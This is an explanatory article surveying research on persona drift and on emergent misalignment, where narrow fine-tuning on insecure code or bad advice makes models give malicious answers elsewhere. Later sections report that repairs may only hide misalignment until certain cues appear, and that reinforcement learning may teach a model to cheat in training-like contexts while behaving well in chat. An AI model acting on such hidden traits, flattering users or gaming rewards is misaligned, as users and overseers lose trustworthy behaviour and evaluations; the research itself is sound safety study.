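Persona drift can make a model lose its assigned persona while the prompt is still in the context. A model that starts out as a boastful hunter may be giving out recipes like any other assistant fifty messages later. This return to the default assistant persona is also a reversion. A model with no assigned persona can also drift away from the default.

### A hundred rounds in character

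Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured this fading in *Persistent Personas?*, using conversations of 102 rounds, where a round is one user message and one reply. Almost no real chat is that long. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models of 4 to 49 billion parameters play eight fictional characters, including Disney's hunter Gaston, the vampire Lestat and the spaceship computer HAL 9000. The system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in character even if someone asked whether it was an AI.

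Half of the conversations were interviews, with questions about the character's childhood or favourite book. The other half used requests people had sent to real chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions after every cut, so any change in the answers had to come from the preceding conversation.

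A language model also rated the replies within the conversations for the character's knowledge, style and consistency. In the task conversations, the ratings had dropped significantly by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they dropped significantly only in the final rounds. The researchers ran each conversation with its messages in two different orders, so it is unlikely that the ratings dropped because the later messages happened to be harder to answer in character.

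The personas faded toward the default but did not disappear. Each model's answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's profile and toward those it gave with no persona. The researchers also looked for words and phrases that distinguished text written with a persona from text written without one, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston and "As an AI" for the model without a persona. They found 41 percent fewer of these after the full conversation than at the start.

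The persona prompt was still in context at the end of every conversation, so a full context can't explain the loss of persona. Each model's longest conversation came to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and every model had room for at least 131,000. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost a significant amount. The analysis treats Gemini as the largest size, so some of the apparent benefit of size may come from other differences between Gemini and the open models.

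As the models reverted, they refused more harmful requests, reaching at least the rate they had without a persona. When Gemma 3 27B played Lestat and a user asked how to kill someone painfully, it began by describing pressure points. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused. But after interviews, the models also refused more harmless requests, such as one asking how to stage a massacre for a television show.

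Luz de Araujo and colleagues also report that the general quality of answers improved as personas faded. This finding is less certain, because the judge model's quality ratings agreed with a human rater's barely more often than chance. For an operator, the more important loss may not look like an error. For example, a tutor that should teach by asking questions can revert to explaining everything directly, even though each explanation may be correct.

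### Drifting away from the default

Lu and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a model starts as the default assistant. They gave their three open models no system prompt and had other language models play the users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. In these conversations they measured the models' position on the Assistant Axis, the direction in the activations that separates the default assistant from other characters.

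The models stayed close to their default persona in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models tested, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, so it probably doesn't depend on one simulated user's habits.

The latest user message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position during its next reply. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near the default. Messages that disclosed distress, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed the model to describe its inner experience moved it away. The same messages predicted only 10 percent of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply. That makes sense if successive messages resemble each other, since the model would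 already be near the position that the new message would lead to.

These results help explain how one conversation can return a model to the default while another moves it away. The Bayesian account of personas from Bigelow and colleagues extends naturally to a conversation. Let $c$ be some other character, $d$ the default assistant, and $e_t$ the evidence for $c$ that round $t$ adds:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(d\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(d)} + e_{\text{prompt}} + \sum_t e_t$$

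Suppose, with invented numbers, training sets the first term to −6 for Gaston and the persona prompt adds 9. The total is 3, which makes Gaston about 20 times as likely as the default assistant. If each exchange about recipes or travel plans subtracts 0.1, the two are equally likely after 30 exchanges, and the default is about 20 times as likely as Gaston after 60. Now suppose a model without a persona prompt starts at −6 for a devoted companion, and each emotional exchange adds 0.5. After 12 exchanges, the companion is as likely as the default assistant.

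In both cases, the model moves toward whichever character the conversation makes more probable. People typically ask an assistant for shortbread recipes, but are more likely to make long late-night confessions to a friend. Recent rounds should count for more than old ones, rather than all rounds counting equally, because the latest message predicts the model's position well.

Drift from the default assistant persona also makes models less safe. Lu and colleagues had models answer an unrelated question in one of 275 roles and then sent a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

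### The agent that stopped being Paul

In February 2026, a user greeted Paul, a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked with its user through the chat service Discord. The agent answered that it couldn't message the user on Discord and referred to Paul as someone else. When the user replied that they were reading its messages on Discord right then, the agent went back to talking as Paul. Fraile Navarro (2026) reconstructed the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* and based a series of experiments on it.

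Between the user's messages, the software sent the agent "heartbeats", scheduled prompts to check whether anything needed attention. Fraile Navarro first suspected that a long run of these had displaced the persona. He ran 46 tests, including a word-for-word replay of the original conversation, with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, and found no failures.

The cause was the harness, the software that runs the agent. It included the persona in the system prompt only for the command that started a session. On later turns, the model still received the whole conversation, but the system prompt contained only the harness's own text. In one recorded session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while all 21 earlier messages remained.

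This fault made it possible to remove the persona prompt while keeping the conversation. In the main experiment, each session had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, followed by the user's original greeting. A session counted as a failure if the agent's reply contained the code word for answering heartbeats, denied the Discord connection or treated Paul as someone else. Follow-up experiments changed what came before the greeting or restored the persona:

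| Persona in the system prompt | Before the greeting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | A human exchange rich in the persona | 0 of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else |
| Removed, then restored for the greeting | Heartbeats | 10 of 10 sessions rescued |

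One heartbeat was enough to make all 10 sessions in its group fail. More heartbeats changed how the agents failed. After one heartbeat, half of the agents answered the greeting with only the heartbeat code word. After 15, none did, and more of them explained that the message was meant for somebody else.

Restoring the prompt also brought the persona back within a single conversation. In all five sessions that tested this, the agent spoke of Paul in the third person while the prompt was missing, then spoke as Paul on the next turn, when the prompt was back. So a system prompt can override recent text that contradicts it, at least about who is speaking.

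The user's correction was much less reliable than it had seemed in February. The same words brought back normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. One agent thought the correction was part of a conversation between the user and Paul and concluded that it was "not for me".

Agents whose conversation returned to normal usually did not regain the persona. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had the persona prompt on every turn. A typical recovered agent said it was Claude, while agents with the prompt called themselves Paul and mentioned the underlying model. In another test, where the greeting left out Paul's name, none of the 10 agents without the prompt showed visible confusion about identity, but all 10 said they were Claude when asked.

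The 1 of 18 and 17 of 17 come from a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro devised after the original one led to disagreements over answers that named both Paul and Claude. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the difference appears under both. The result from the 20 sessions with a human exchange is more uncertain. He counted only visible confusion in those sessions and didn't add the question about identity until later experiments, so some of those agents might also have called themselves Claude if asked.

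It is also unclear what the agents reverted to. Fraile Navarro interprets the result as a return to the identity the model learned in training. But the harness's system prompt remained after the persona disappeared, and the harness's assistant is also called Claude, so the agents may have been following that prompt instead. Repeating the test with a harness whose assistant has a different name could distinguish these explanations.

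All of the experiments used one model and one harness. The heartbeats came in quick succession rather than being spread over days, and they differ from human exchanges in content as well as in sender. The results also don't show that supplying the prompt on every turn prevents gradual drift. Luz de Araujo and colleagues supplied it on every turn, and their personas still faded. Their conversations were much longer, and they measured knowledge, style and personality, which can fade while the model still gives the right name.

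The fault is easy to fix. Three months after the incident, other developers reported the same problem in OpenClaw, the software Paul ran on, and its maintainers changed it to supply the persona on every turn by default. Until then, the software could also hide the fault, because it removed heartbeat code words from replies before delivering them. For 9 of the 37 failed replies, the user would have received nothing.

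### What an earlier persona leaves behind

An operator may want to replace one persona with another during a conversation. Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that processes both images and text. They gave it a personality, ran one round of dialogue, and then added a prompt for the opposite personality. The table compares its questionnaire scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with those of a fresh conversation that had only the second personality:

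| Second personality | No personality | Fresh conversation | After a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| High extraversion | 3.38 | 5.00 | 3.88 |
| Low openness | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3.33 | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| Low agreeableness | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| High neuroticism | 2.88 | 4.50 | 4.38 |
| Low neuroticism | 2.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Low extraversion | 3.38 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| High conscientiousness | 3.33 | 4.56 | 4.89 |

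The second personality took hold in every case, but after the switch it was clearly weaker for high extraversion and low openness. Most of the other differences were small, and high conscientiousness was slightly stronger. So an earlier persona can still have an effect after a switch, but it doesn't always. This test covers one small model after a single round.

Jia and colleagues suggest that the first personality interferes with the second, but they didn't test how. One plausible explanation is that the first prompt and the reply written under it both stay in the context as evidence for the first personality. Because the researchers left both in place, their results can't show whether the first prompt or the first reply weakens the new personality more.

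An operator who replaces the system prompt removes only the old instruction. Rewriting the old replies in a neutral voice removes more traces of the first persona, and starting a new conversation removes all of them. If the weights are the same and no steering is applied, the first persona has no effect on a new conversation that uses the second prompt.

Starting a new conversation is not guaranteed to clear a persona if the service carries over stored memories. It also loses whatever the old conversation had established, such as a customer's tax details. The operator can copy those facts into the new context, but a summary the model wrote under the old persona may carry over some of its manner.

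### Which reminders help

Repeating the persona is the obvious remedy for drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of repeating it across 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student.

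Every four turns, four language models rated the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, giving a total between 0 and 54. With no intervention, the average total fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28, even though the persona prompt stayed in the context throughout.

The researchers tried two fixed messages. One told the model in two sentences to remember its persona, and the other repeated the full persona prompt. They sent each message either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its value at turn 4. In another condition, a second model compared the current symptoms with those at turn 4 and wrote a specific instruction, for example to show more restlessness in the situation under discussion. The software removed every message after the student's next reply.

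| Intervention | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when the score moves | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when the score moves | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, when the score moves | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

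Every intervention slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The full persona worked better overall than the short reminder. When the persona was a student with moderate symptoms, the short reminder had no significant effect, perhaps because a mild persona is harder to restore with a general hint.

Sending reminders only when the score moved had no overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. Drift triggered four or five reminders in a typical conversation, compared with three on the schedule. An operator who wants a simple remedy can repeat the full persona every few messages without monitoring the score.

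The benefit of repeating the persona wore off quickly. From one rating to the next, the average score rose 0.8 points if the full persona had been repeated in between and fell 5.2 points if it hadn't. Some of that difference comes from the first few turns, when no conversation had received a reminder yet and scores were falling fast in all of them. Repeating the persona five times instead of three slowed the decline only slightly more.

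The first reminder may have come too late. Without intervention, the score fell by 19.9 points, and the estimated later decline of 2.39 points per rating accounts for about 12 of them. The score had already dropped the other 8 points by turn 8, before the first reminder. The same calculation for the specific instructions gives a loss of about 6 points by turn 8 and less than 2 afterwards. An earlier reminder might therefore help more than a better one, but Leins and colleagues didn't test that.

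The 87 percent figure should be treated with some caution. The model that wrote the specific instructions worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so it could improve the score without making the student more convincing. Its target was the score from turn 4, which may not have matched the intended persona. The researchers also tested specific instructions only with the trigger, so we can't tell how well they would work on a schedule.

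A more general problem with the measure is that real students might also score lower late in a conversation, because a student who has already told a friend about the lost homework and the missed deadline has fewer symptoms left to mention. The study has no human conversations to compare with. But the specific instructions kept the score fairly steady, so the models could have gone on showing symptoms if the context had called for them.

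### Why a persona fades

Researchers have offered three main explanations for drift. Each fits some of these results and fails on others.

Attention decay is the idea that a growing conversation dilutes the persona prompt. Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed it in 2024 after finding drift within eight rounds, according to Leins and colleagues. Every new token competes with the prompt for attention. Suppose that a persona prompt has 200 tokens and that each gets ten times as much attention as a token of conversation. After $n$ tokens of conversation, the prompt's share is

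$$\frac{200\times10}{200\times10+n}$$

This gives 67 percent after 1,000 tokens, 17 percent after 10,000 and less than 3 percent after 75,000. The numbers are invented, and a trained model may give the prompt far more weight when the prompt matters. But the formula shows why repeating the persona near the end of the context should help, as it did for the ADHD student.

Dilution can't be the whole cause, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that task conversations weakened personas more than interviews did, even when the conversations were the same length in tokens. Dilution also can't explain what happened in Lu and colleagues' therapy conversations, which had no persona prompt to dilute.

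A second explanation is that training made the default assistant persona very probable, so the model returns to it when nothing keeps it in another persona. This would explain why, in *Persistent Personas?*, both the questionnaire answers and the wording became more like those of the model without a persona. Dilution alone would predict that the Gaston persona weakens, but not what replaces it. A return to the default may also explain why earlier studies found little drift in student personas with mild or no symptoms, which start closer to the default. But it can't explain why models with no persona move away from the default when a user is distressed.

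A model can imitate the earlier replies in a conversation, since they are examples of how the speaker talks. This is consistent with the therapy conversations, the traces of the old persona that remain after a switch, and the 20 sessions in which a human exchange seemed to sustain the Paul persona without its prompt. It also explains why a page of plain recipes weakens the Gaston persona.

The Gaston persona had weakened by the end of the interviews, and the questionnaire scores had moved toward the default well before that. This is hard to explain by imitation, because if only earlier replies mattered, a hundred answers in Gaston's voice should have strengthened the persona. The ADHD student persona also faded quickly, while talking about the situations where the symptoms should appear.

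The most plausible account combines all three explanations. The conversation gradually outweighs the persona prompt, its content pushes the model toward one character or another, and the model is most likely to end up in its default persona when the content is neutral or consists of ordinary tasks. But none of these studies measured attention during the drift, so the evidence for dilution is indirect.

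A fairly easy experiment could test whether imitation or dilution matters more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues already have conversations in which the same models answered the same messages with no persona. They could take one of these, cut or pad it to the length of a conversation with Gaston's replies, put Gaston's system prompt in front, and ask the test questions. The persona should be much weaker after the plain replies than after Gaston's if imitation matters most, and about equally weak after both if dilution does.

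### Prompted and fine-tuned personas

Fine-tuning might avoid some of this drift, because a persona trained into the weights affects the computation of every token and doesn't compete with the conversation for attention. Only tests over long conversations can show whether such a persona lasts longer.

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, simulated meetings of a United States appeals court, an American school board and a New Zealand district council. They turned recordings of real meetings into transcripts that name each speaker, then used the transcripts to train LoRA adapters for three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters. Both the fine-tuned models and the comparison models, which had no fine-tuning, received detailed prompts with the speaker's views, sample remarks and habits, such as how often they ask questions.

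To measure how closely the models imitated a speaker, the researchers trained a classifier for each person to tell that person's remarks from everyone else's. They then counted how many simulated remarks it accepted as genuine. To measure drift, they compared the first and last tenth of each simulated meeting. These are the results for models whose transcripts also labelled actions such as proposing a motion:

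| Model | Accepted, prompt only | Accepted, fine-tuned | Size of change, prompt only | Size of change, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 53% | 2 points | 14 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38% | 59% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 36% | 61% | 7 points | 9 points |

Fine-tuning made the personas much more faithful but not clearly more stable, since the acceptance rate changed at least as much over a meeting as it did with prompts alone. A classifier's accuracy at picking the right speaker out of the whole group changed less for the fine-tuned versions of GPT-OSS and Qwen than for the prompted ones, but slightly more for the fine-tuned Llama. Many of these differences are within the margins of error.

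The test also favored prompting. Merrill and Srivastava cut the conversation history to 1,024 tokens to match the training data, so a long meeting could never accumulate enough text to dilute the persona prompt. A fair comparison would keep the full history and run for as long as the conversations in *Persistent Personas?*.

Training on long conversations may keep a persona more stable than training on single remarks. Leins and colleagues report that Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues reduced inconsistency by more than 55 percent using reinforcement learning over many turns, with a reward for staying consistent with the persona. This result covers drift within a conversation, not whether a trained persona survives further training.

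The default assistant is also a trained persona, and its developers put far more work into it than others put into an adapter for a persona such as a school board member. It still drifted within 15 turns when Lu and colleagues' simulated users talked about their troubles. Training a persona into the weights may protect it from dilution, but the conversation can still move the model away from it.

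## How far a trained persona spreads, and whether it can be removed

Fine-tuning can change a model's persona even when the training data describe no persona. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. Anyone who trains a model on a narrow task therefore needs to find out what else the training changed and how to undo it.

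### From insecure code to a bad character

Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Matched control data did not produce it, so programming data as such was not the cause (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *An Emergent Mirage*). Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice, tips for extreme sports, and even a set of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced it with reinforcement learning and found it in models that had never had safety training.

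In the usual test, the model answers eight harmless questions many times, and another model judges the answers. When Li and colleagues trained Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice, only 4.48 percent of its answers were both coherent and misaligned, so a user could easily have a long chat with it and notice nothing. The change also differs from a jailbreak, because the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions but responds to harmful requests largely as it did before. Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on a standard set of harmful requests.

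### Why a narrow lesson spreads

In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the explanation starts from the many personas a model learns in pre-training, some of them careless or dishonest. We can write the probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ as a sum over characters $c$:

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_c p(c\mid x)\;p(y\mid x, c)$$

Training on flawed code has to raise $p(y\mid x)$ for that code. It could do so by changing how the helpful assistant writes programs, which means changing $p(y\mid x,c)$ for that one character. Or it could raise $p(c\mid x)$ for a character who would sabotage a program anyway. Raising the saboteur's probability helps with every training example, and the model already learned that character in pre-training. The saboteur also gives bad advice about marriage, but the training data contain no questions about marriage, so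 training doesn't penalize this.

Researchers have found direct evidence for such characters inside models. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after fine-tuning, and found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the misalignment more than any other. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did the same for four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering a well-behaved model with a single feature made as many as 62 percent of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

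A model may be able to learn a narrow task without misbehaving elsewhere, through a solution that training rarely finds. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a solution by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task. It found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well while keeping the model better behaved elsewhere.

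The mathematics of LoRA suggests where the new behaviour should appear. A rank-1 adapter adds $(a\cdot h)\,b$ to a layer's output, so $b$ sets what changes and $a$ sets where. Each training step moves $a$ along the activation $h_i$ of a training example. If we ignore the random starting values and assume that all $n$ examples contribute equally, with weight $k$, then for a new text

$$a\cdot h \;\approx\; k\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\cdot h \;=\; nk\,(\mu\cdot h)$$

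where $\mu$ is the average training activation. Suppose $\mu$ = (4, 3), with the first entry standing for "this is code" and the second for "someone wants help". A new programming request at (4, 3) gives a product of 25. A request for help with a shelf, at (0, 5), gives 15, so the adapter changes that answer 60 percent as much although no shelf appeared in training. A text at (−3, 4) gives zero. A real model has many layers that change together, so this is only a sketch.

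Li and colleagues found that models trained on harmful data tended to give less evil answers to prompts that were further from that data. They tested 12 combinations of six models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and four harmful datasets. Before the harmful training, they recorded the models' activations and calculated how far the activation for each of 822 real chat prompts pointed away from the average for the training prompts. GPT-5.4 then rated the trained models' answers for evil from 0 to 100. The average correlation between a prompt's distance and its answer's rating was −0.73. The original models showed almost no correlation (−0.07).

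That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. It comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that gave the best result, so a prediction for one prompt would be much less accurate. But the pattern also held at many other layers, and a second experiment supports it. The researchers rewrote advice as code without changing its content, so that the recorder solos became the return value of a function called preferred_music_style. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. Across these pairs, the code version caused 52.5 percent less misalignment on average. The test questions look like requests for advice, so the code versions were further from them.

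### Is it a persona?

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not the arrival of a general evil persona. To test this, they compared models trained on insecure code with the same four models under an evil system prompt, or with eight evil answers in the context. The correlation is between distance from the training data and evil:

| Condition | Average correlation | Range over four models | Average evil score |
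|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 | 27.7 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil answers in the context | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 | 17.5 |

I would not put much weight on the averages for the prompted models, which differ wildly from one another.

For Olmo, the evil prompt produced the same pattern as the fine-tuning (−0.66 against −0.65). The comparison also doesn't rule out a persona that depends on context, because an evil system prompt is evidence for the evil character in every conversation, while fine-tuning may raise $p(c\mid x)$ mainly for requests that resemble the training data.

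Their stronger evidence comes from comparing directions in the models' activations. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from each fine-tuned model by subtracting average activations, as for a steering vector. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. If medical advice and insecure code had activated the same bad persona, their directions should have been similar. Training may select among several bad personas, or the effect of insecure code may need a different explanation.

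### Predicting the spread

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether a trait's strength on the training topic predicts its strength elsewhere. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give either unsafe advice (on medicine or extreme sports) or sycophantic advice (on law or medicine). They varied the learning rate, the amount of data, the LoRA rank and other settings, then counted how often each model showed the trait on its training topic ($p_{\text{in}}$) and on another topic ($p_{\text{out}}$). The results fell close to a line:

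$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. With the invented values $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84 percent of the time would give unsafe cooking advice 62 percent of the time. If gentler training lowered the medical rate to 50 percent, the cooking rate would fall to 31 percent.

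Each pair of topics has its own line, which different models largely share. In the 14 pairs in the main comparison, the line accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation. It was less reliable for models left out of the fit, where it typically accounted for 67 percent of the variation for unsafe advice and 94 percent for sycophancy. OLMo-3-7B was one exception to the shared pattern. Its unsafe advice spread from sports to medicine with a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the other models.

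Adjusting the usual training settings does little to contain a trait while still teaching it. A smaller learning rate or a lower LoRA rank mostly moves a model along the same line, so the trait spreads less only because the model has learned less of it.

Changing which layers to train did alter the slope. For unsafe advice, the slope was shallower when training only the last three layers than when training only the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. When OLMo learned unsafe medical advice, for example, the slope for sports advice was 1.15 with the first three layers, 0.82 with all layers and 0.69 with the last three. At the same high rate of unsafe medical advice, models trained in their last layers gave less unsafe advice on other topics. The experiments did not test whether three late layers can also learn a demanding skill.

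Sycophancy spread whichever layers the researchers trained. A model that flattered users about legal questions flattered them about as often on everything else. The cause of the layer effect is unknown. Steering produced the most unsafe advice at middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth, so the layers where a vector best elicits a trait don't explain where training makes the trait spread.

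### Training a character on purpose

Developers also deliberately use this tendency to spread. In character training, they give the default assistant chosen traits that they want to appear everywhere. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* reports that in late 2025, Claude models began to describe a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced. A researcher extracted long passages of it from a model, and Anthropic then confirmed that it had trained models on the document.

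Commercial developers publish few details of the method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built an open version and used it to train 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, into three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. It has three stages:

1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous one includes a willingness to tease gently.
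2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same prompts without it. Training then makes the in-character answer $y^{+}$ more probable relative to the plain answer $y^{-}$.
3. The newly trained model writes 10,000 texts about its own character, such as a biography of itself, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. A last round of training uses all 12,000.

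The second stage uses direct preference optimization, whose main term is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(0.1\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+})}{\pi_0(y^{+})} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-})}{\pi_0(y^{-})}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The error falls as the in-character answer becomes more probable relative to the plain one than it was under the original model. The small model never has the constitution in its context, so it has to learn to answer in character by default.

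Researchers tested how well personas last by asking models 500 questions and adding one of eight instructions to drop any role-play and answer as their real self. A separate classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. Personas set by a system prompt were easy to remove, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Personas created by activation steering persisted well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas persisted best on average.

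The Bayesian account of personas can explain this. A system prompt adds evidence for a character, and an instruction to stop role-playing can cancel that evidence. Training changes how likely each character is before any prompt, so the model reverts to the trained character when told to be its "real self".

A second test started each conversation with a plain answer from the original model. The trained model then had to reply to "Tell me more". The table shows the classifier's score, where 1 is perfect:

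| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two stages only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| All three stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Without the self-written texts, the models more often returned to the plain voice of the earlier answer. The test covers only a single reply, though.

Character training affected traits well beyond those in the constitution. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly offered the models two traits from a list of about 150, told them to adopt one without naming it, and had a judge model identify which they had chosen. Training on the loving constitution made the models avoid opposing traits such as arrogance. It also made the three models' trait rankings more alike, raising their average correlation from 0.44 to 0.87.

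The researchers report little or no loss of ability except with the malicious persona, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, Qwen fell from 54.7 percent to 47.4 with the loving persona and 47.9 with one devoted to human flourishing. Both drops are several times the margin of error. The same two versions gained more than ten points on another test, WinoGrande, so character training did not make Qwen uniformly worse.

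### Going back to saved weights

People mean different things by "removing" a trait. The most complete method is to restore the earlier weights. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

Restoring a copy of the weights saved before the update undoes every change the update made to them, so nobody has to find which changes caused the flattery. It also discards any improvements from the update. If the update is stored as an adapter, unloading the adapter has the same effect. Neither method removes flattering replies already in a conversation.

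### Training the trait away

A developer who wants to remove a trained persona but keep the other results of training can train the model further on good examples. This can seem to require little data. Wang and colleagues restored alignment in an emergently misaligned model with a few hundred harmless samples.

Rao and colleagues tested how firmly such a repair holds by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice failed to bring it back, which looked even better than OpenAI's result. When the researchers noticed the difference in length and corrected it, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again. The model may at first have learned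 to write long answers more than to give good ones. The study used one model and mainly one topic, so the speed of repair in general remains uncertain, but any claim of a quick repair now needs a check on answer length.

A clean test result after such training is also weaker evidence than it seems. Rao and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of the eight questions, or 400 in all. Even if all 400 were fine, the true rate of bad answers to those questions could be as high as about 0.75 percent (the usual 95 percent bound, 3 divided by the number of trials), and the rate on other questions would remain unknown.

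Tiny changes to a question can also matter. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight questions, in 200 variations. The meaning stayed the same, but the evil score for a question varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model. These models had not been repaired, but the result suggests that a developer who tests a repaired model only on the original wording can easily miss what is left of the persona.

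Parts of a trained persona may remain after attempts to remove it and appear only in particular contexts. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Jan Dubiński and colleagues report that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it until certain cues appear in the context. A forum essay, *RL creates split personas*, argues that reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it teaches a model to adopt whichever persona earns the reward in a given context. A model could then cheat in what looks like a training exercise and behave well in a chat. The essay offers no new experiments, and its author presents the idea as unproven.

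Researchers could test whether a trait was erased or only hidden by measuring how quickly a model relearns it. They could train a repaired model and an untouched one on the same harmful data, with answer lengths matched, and count the examples each needs before it misbehaves. If the repaired model needs far fewer, the repair did not fully erase the trait.

### Suppressing the trait while the model runs

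Steering can counteract a trait without further training. Vetter and colleagues brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misalignment by steering single features. Strengthening features that fine-tuning has weakened can also help. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activity had dropped most and found several that could realign the model when turned back up. Many of these did little to misalign the original model when turned down, so their weakening is probably only part of the cause.

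Another option is to delete a direction from the activations. If $v$ is a misalignment direction of length 1, the software replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

Li and colleagues tried this on the Olmo model they had trained on bad medical advice. Deleting the model's own misalignment direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, but deleting the direction from the insecure-code version of Olmo raised it to 15.28 percent. They don't explain the rise, but one possibility is that this direction overlaps with something that was suppressing the bad advice. An operator therefore can't assume that deleting a misalignment direction taken from one model will make another model safer.

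Suppressing a trait, whether by activation capping or another method, leaves the trained weights unchanged. The suppression lasts only as long as the software applies it to every request, so a fault like the one that dropped Paul's persona prompt after the first turn would bring the trait back.

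## Whether a quick change adds an ability or selects one already there

Vetter and colleagues brought misaligned models back to nearly normal behaviour by steering a single feature, with no further training. This suggests the models still had the ability to behave well. Other quick changes may also bring out something the model could already do. But some have to add something new, such as a tax rate that came into force after the model's training ended.

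### What each explanation predicts

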